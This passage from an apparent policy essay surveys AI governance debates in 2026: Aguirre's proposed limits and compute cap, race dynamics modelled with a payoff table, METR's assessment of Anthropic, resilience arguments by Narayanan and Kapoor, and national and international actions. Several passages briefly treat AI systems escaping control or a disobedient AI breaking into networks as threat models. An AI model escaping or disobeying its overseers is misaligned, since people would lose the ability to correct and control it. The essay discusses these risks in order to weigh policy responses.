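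Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes allowing systems with one or two of these properties. A protein-structure model can be highly intelligent in one field, and a self-driving car can act independently on the road, but neither could run a company or plan a war.

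Aguirre's proposal reflects the role of agents in the argument, since a system that can't act independently is less able to turn ability into control, even if it has the wrong goals. He would enforce the rule by limiting computing power, including a cap of 10^27 operations on training, and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combined all three properties.

Kaplan's figures are a problem for that cap, because most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than a tenth of it. The boundary is also hard to maintain, because a general chatbot becomes much more autonomous when someone connects it to a web browser, a bank account and a program that keeps prompting it to work. The model's developer may have no part in this. The agents in the Hugging Face incident already had a good deal of all three properties.

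### Competition, enforcement and lost benefits

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would rush ahead. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre describes four ways a race between companies or countries could end. They might stop by agreement or force, one might win and stop the others, they might destroy each other's ability to continue, or they might all reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks no group of people could plausibly win, because governments would attack a rival that was about to win, and if nobody attacked, the AI systems would escape control.

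The objection's strength depends largely on whether governments agree with him about that. Suppose two countries each choose to slow down or race, and one of them scores the results as follows.

| Its choice | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would score 3 if they slowed down and only 1 if they raced. But if the winner of a race would lose control of its own AI, winning might be worth only 1 instead of 4. Racing then always scores 1, while slowing down scores 3p on average, where p is the chance that the other country also slows down. A country should therefore slow down if p is greater than one-third. It would no longer gain by cheating, but it still needs some reason to trust the other country to slow down.

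A country that is behind in AI may distrust a coordinated slowdown. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese website 虎嗅网, argues that Pachocki's proposal would work as an uneven brake, because a country trying to catch up never will if everyone slows down, and international standards and audits would write the leaders' position into law. It also finds a contradiction in Pachocki's plan to solve alignment with an automated researcher that people might not understand either. These are a commentator's opinions, not Chinese policy, but treaty negotiators would have to address them.

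Enforcement would be difficult even between governments that trusted each other. Treaty plans often rely on monitoring large groups of AI chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. backslashN argues that if companies can train leading models with less computing power than outsiders thought, smaller, unmonitored groups of computers could become dangerous sooner.

Inspectors would also need to see what companies were doing. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although Amodei had called for a slowdown.

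METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning behind the assessment. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but it means an agreement to slow down would probably need inspectors who could see secrets without publishing them.

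Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measurements: the share of AI research that AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Slowing down would also do harm, because people might die of diseases that a more capable system could have helped to cure. Aguirre can reply that narrow systems and less autonomous ones would still provide many of the benefits. This is plausible for predicting protein structures, but the mathematical results of 2026 came largely from general-purpose models, so a ban on combining abilities could delay discoveries that specialised systems would not make.

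Pachocki takes the need for defence more seriously than any other argument for continuing AI development quickly. Good AI systems could find flaws before attackers do, or stop other AI systems that have escaped control. He warns against using this need as an excuse for recklessness, but it makes a long pause harder to justify if some developers would ignore the pause.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* concludes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI a good deal, despite the costs of delay. Its conclusions about which kinds of restraint would work in practice, especially between countries, are much less certain. That seems right, because it is much easier to argue for being able to slow down than to show that any existing institution could organise a slowdown.

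### Resilience

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should put most of their effort into preparing society for dangerous AI abilities, rather than rely on keeping those abilities out of people's hands.

They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which they identify by three signs. Such measures restrict activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal democratic procedures, for example through emergency powers. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger the justification it needs.

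Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technology that governments have kept from spreading, but making them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has no equivalent barrier, because researchers everywhere know the main techniques and rivals can match the best models within months. If restrictions delay the spread of AI by only a few months, governments that insist on them will have to keep adding more, perhaps by licensing each model or banning companies from publishing models that anyone can download.

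Some people in the debate over these rules cite the history of encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use the software. Courts and later administrations relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Security researchers have also spent years sharing automated tools that find software flaws. Those tools were already superhuman in speed and scale, but they helped defenders too, often more than attackers, because defenders had better access to their own systems.

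The essay proposes using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying experts who report flaws. It also recommends better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call efforts such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

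Resilience makes most sense to someone who accepts premise 3 but doubts premise 4. An AI system that hacks better than anyone gains little power if hospitals keep working and banks can restore their records. Resilience would also help if premise 5 were true, since a well-secured network is harder for a disobedient AI to enter. It offers less protection against a system that people have already put in charge of the network.

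The main reply is that resilience may come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy because companies have to reorganise their work. But they concede that attackers don't have to wait for this, and that earlier periods were painful, such as when 15-year-olds could bring down the largest shopping websites.

Suppose attackers get a new hacking ability six months after a leading company develops it, and a hospital needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable software. The hospital is exposed for a year. A restriction that delayed attackers by another three months would cut that to nine months, while halving the hospital's replacement time would cut it to three. The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's priorities, but also shows why restrictions can be worth having during the slower work of replacing software.

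Governments might be slow to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to cooperate, and that the US government is not good at this. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler, and many people find it satisfying because those companies create the risk.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They therefore reject both preparing mainly for superintelligence and leaving institutions as they are. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence.

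This position is stronger than the claim that AI is an ordinary product, but it still depends on organisations having time to change. If automated research shortened the interval between new dangerous abilities from a year to a month, a hospital that needed 18 months to respond would fall further behind with each one.

### How far governments have gone

No government has adopted anything like Aguirre's limits or the ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The strictest laws in force require developers to test, report and prepare, but let them decide how capable to make their next model.

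The US federal government has resisted going further, and has been more willing to restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power than what American companies can build. President Donald Trump announced a task force on superintelligence in October 2026 and has accepted that AI needs careful management. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). On the same day, a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

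China regulates its own companies more closely. Since 2023 many providers of public chatbots have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, though these rules target political content at least as much as dangerous abilities. In July 2025 China also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports a more defensive proposal, made in October, to control exports of 23 AI technologies. Officials said one aim was to prevent misuse, but most of the technology would remain freely exportable.

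Smaller groups have made voluntary agreements. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

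Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A year is very short for a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate in detail and nearly two more to come into force, even though the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it.
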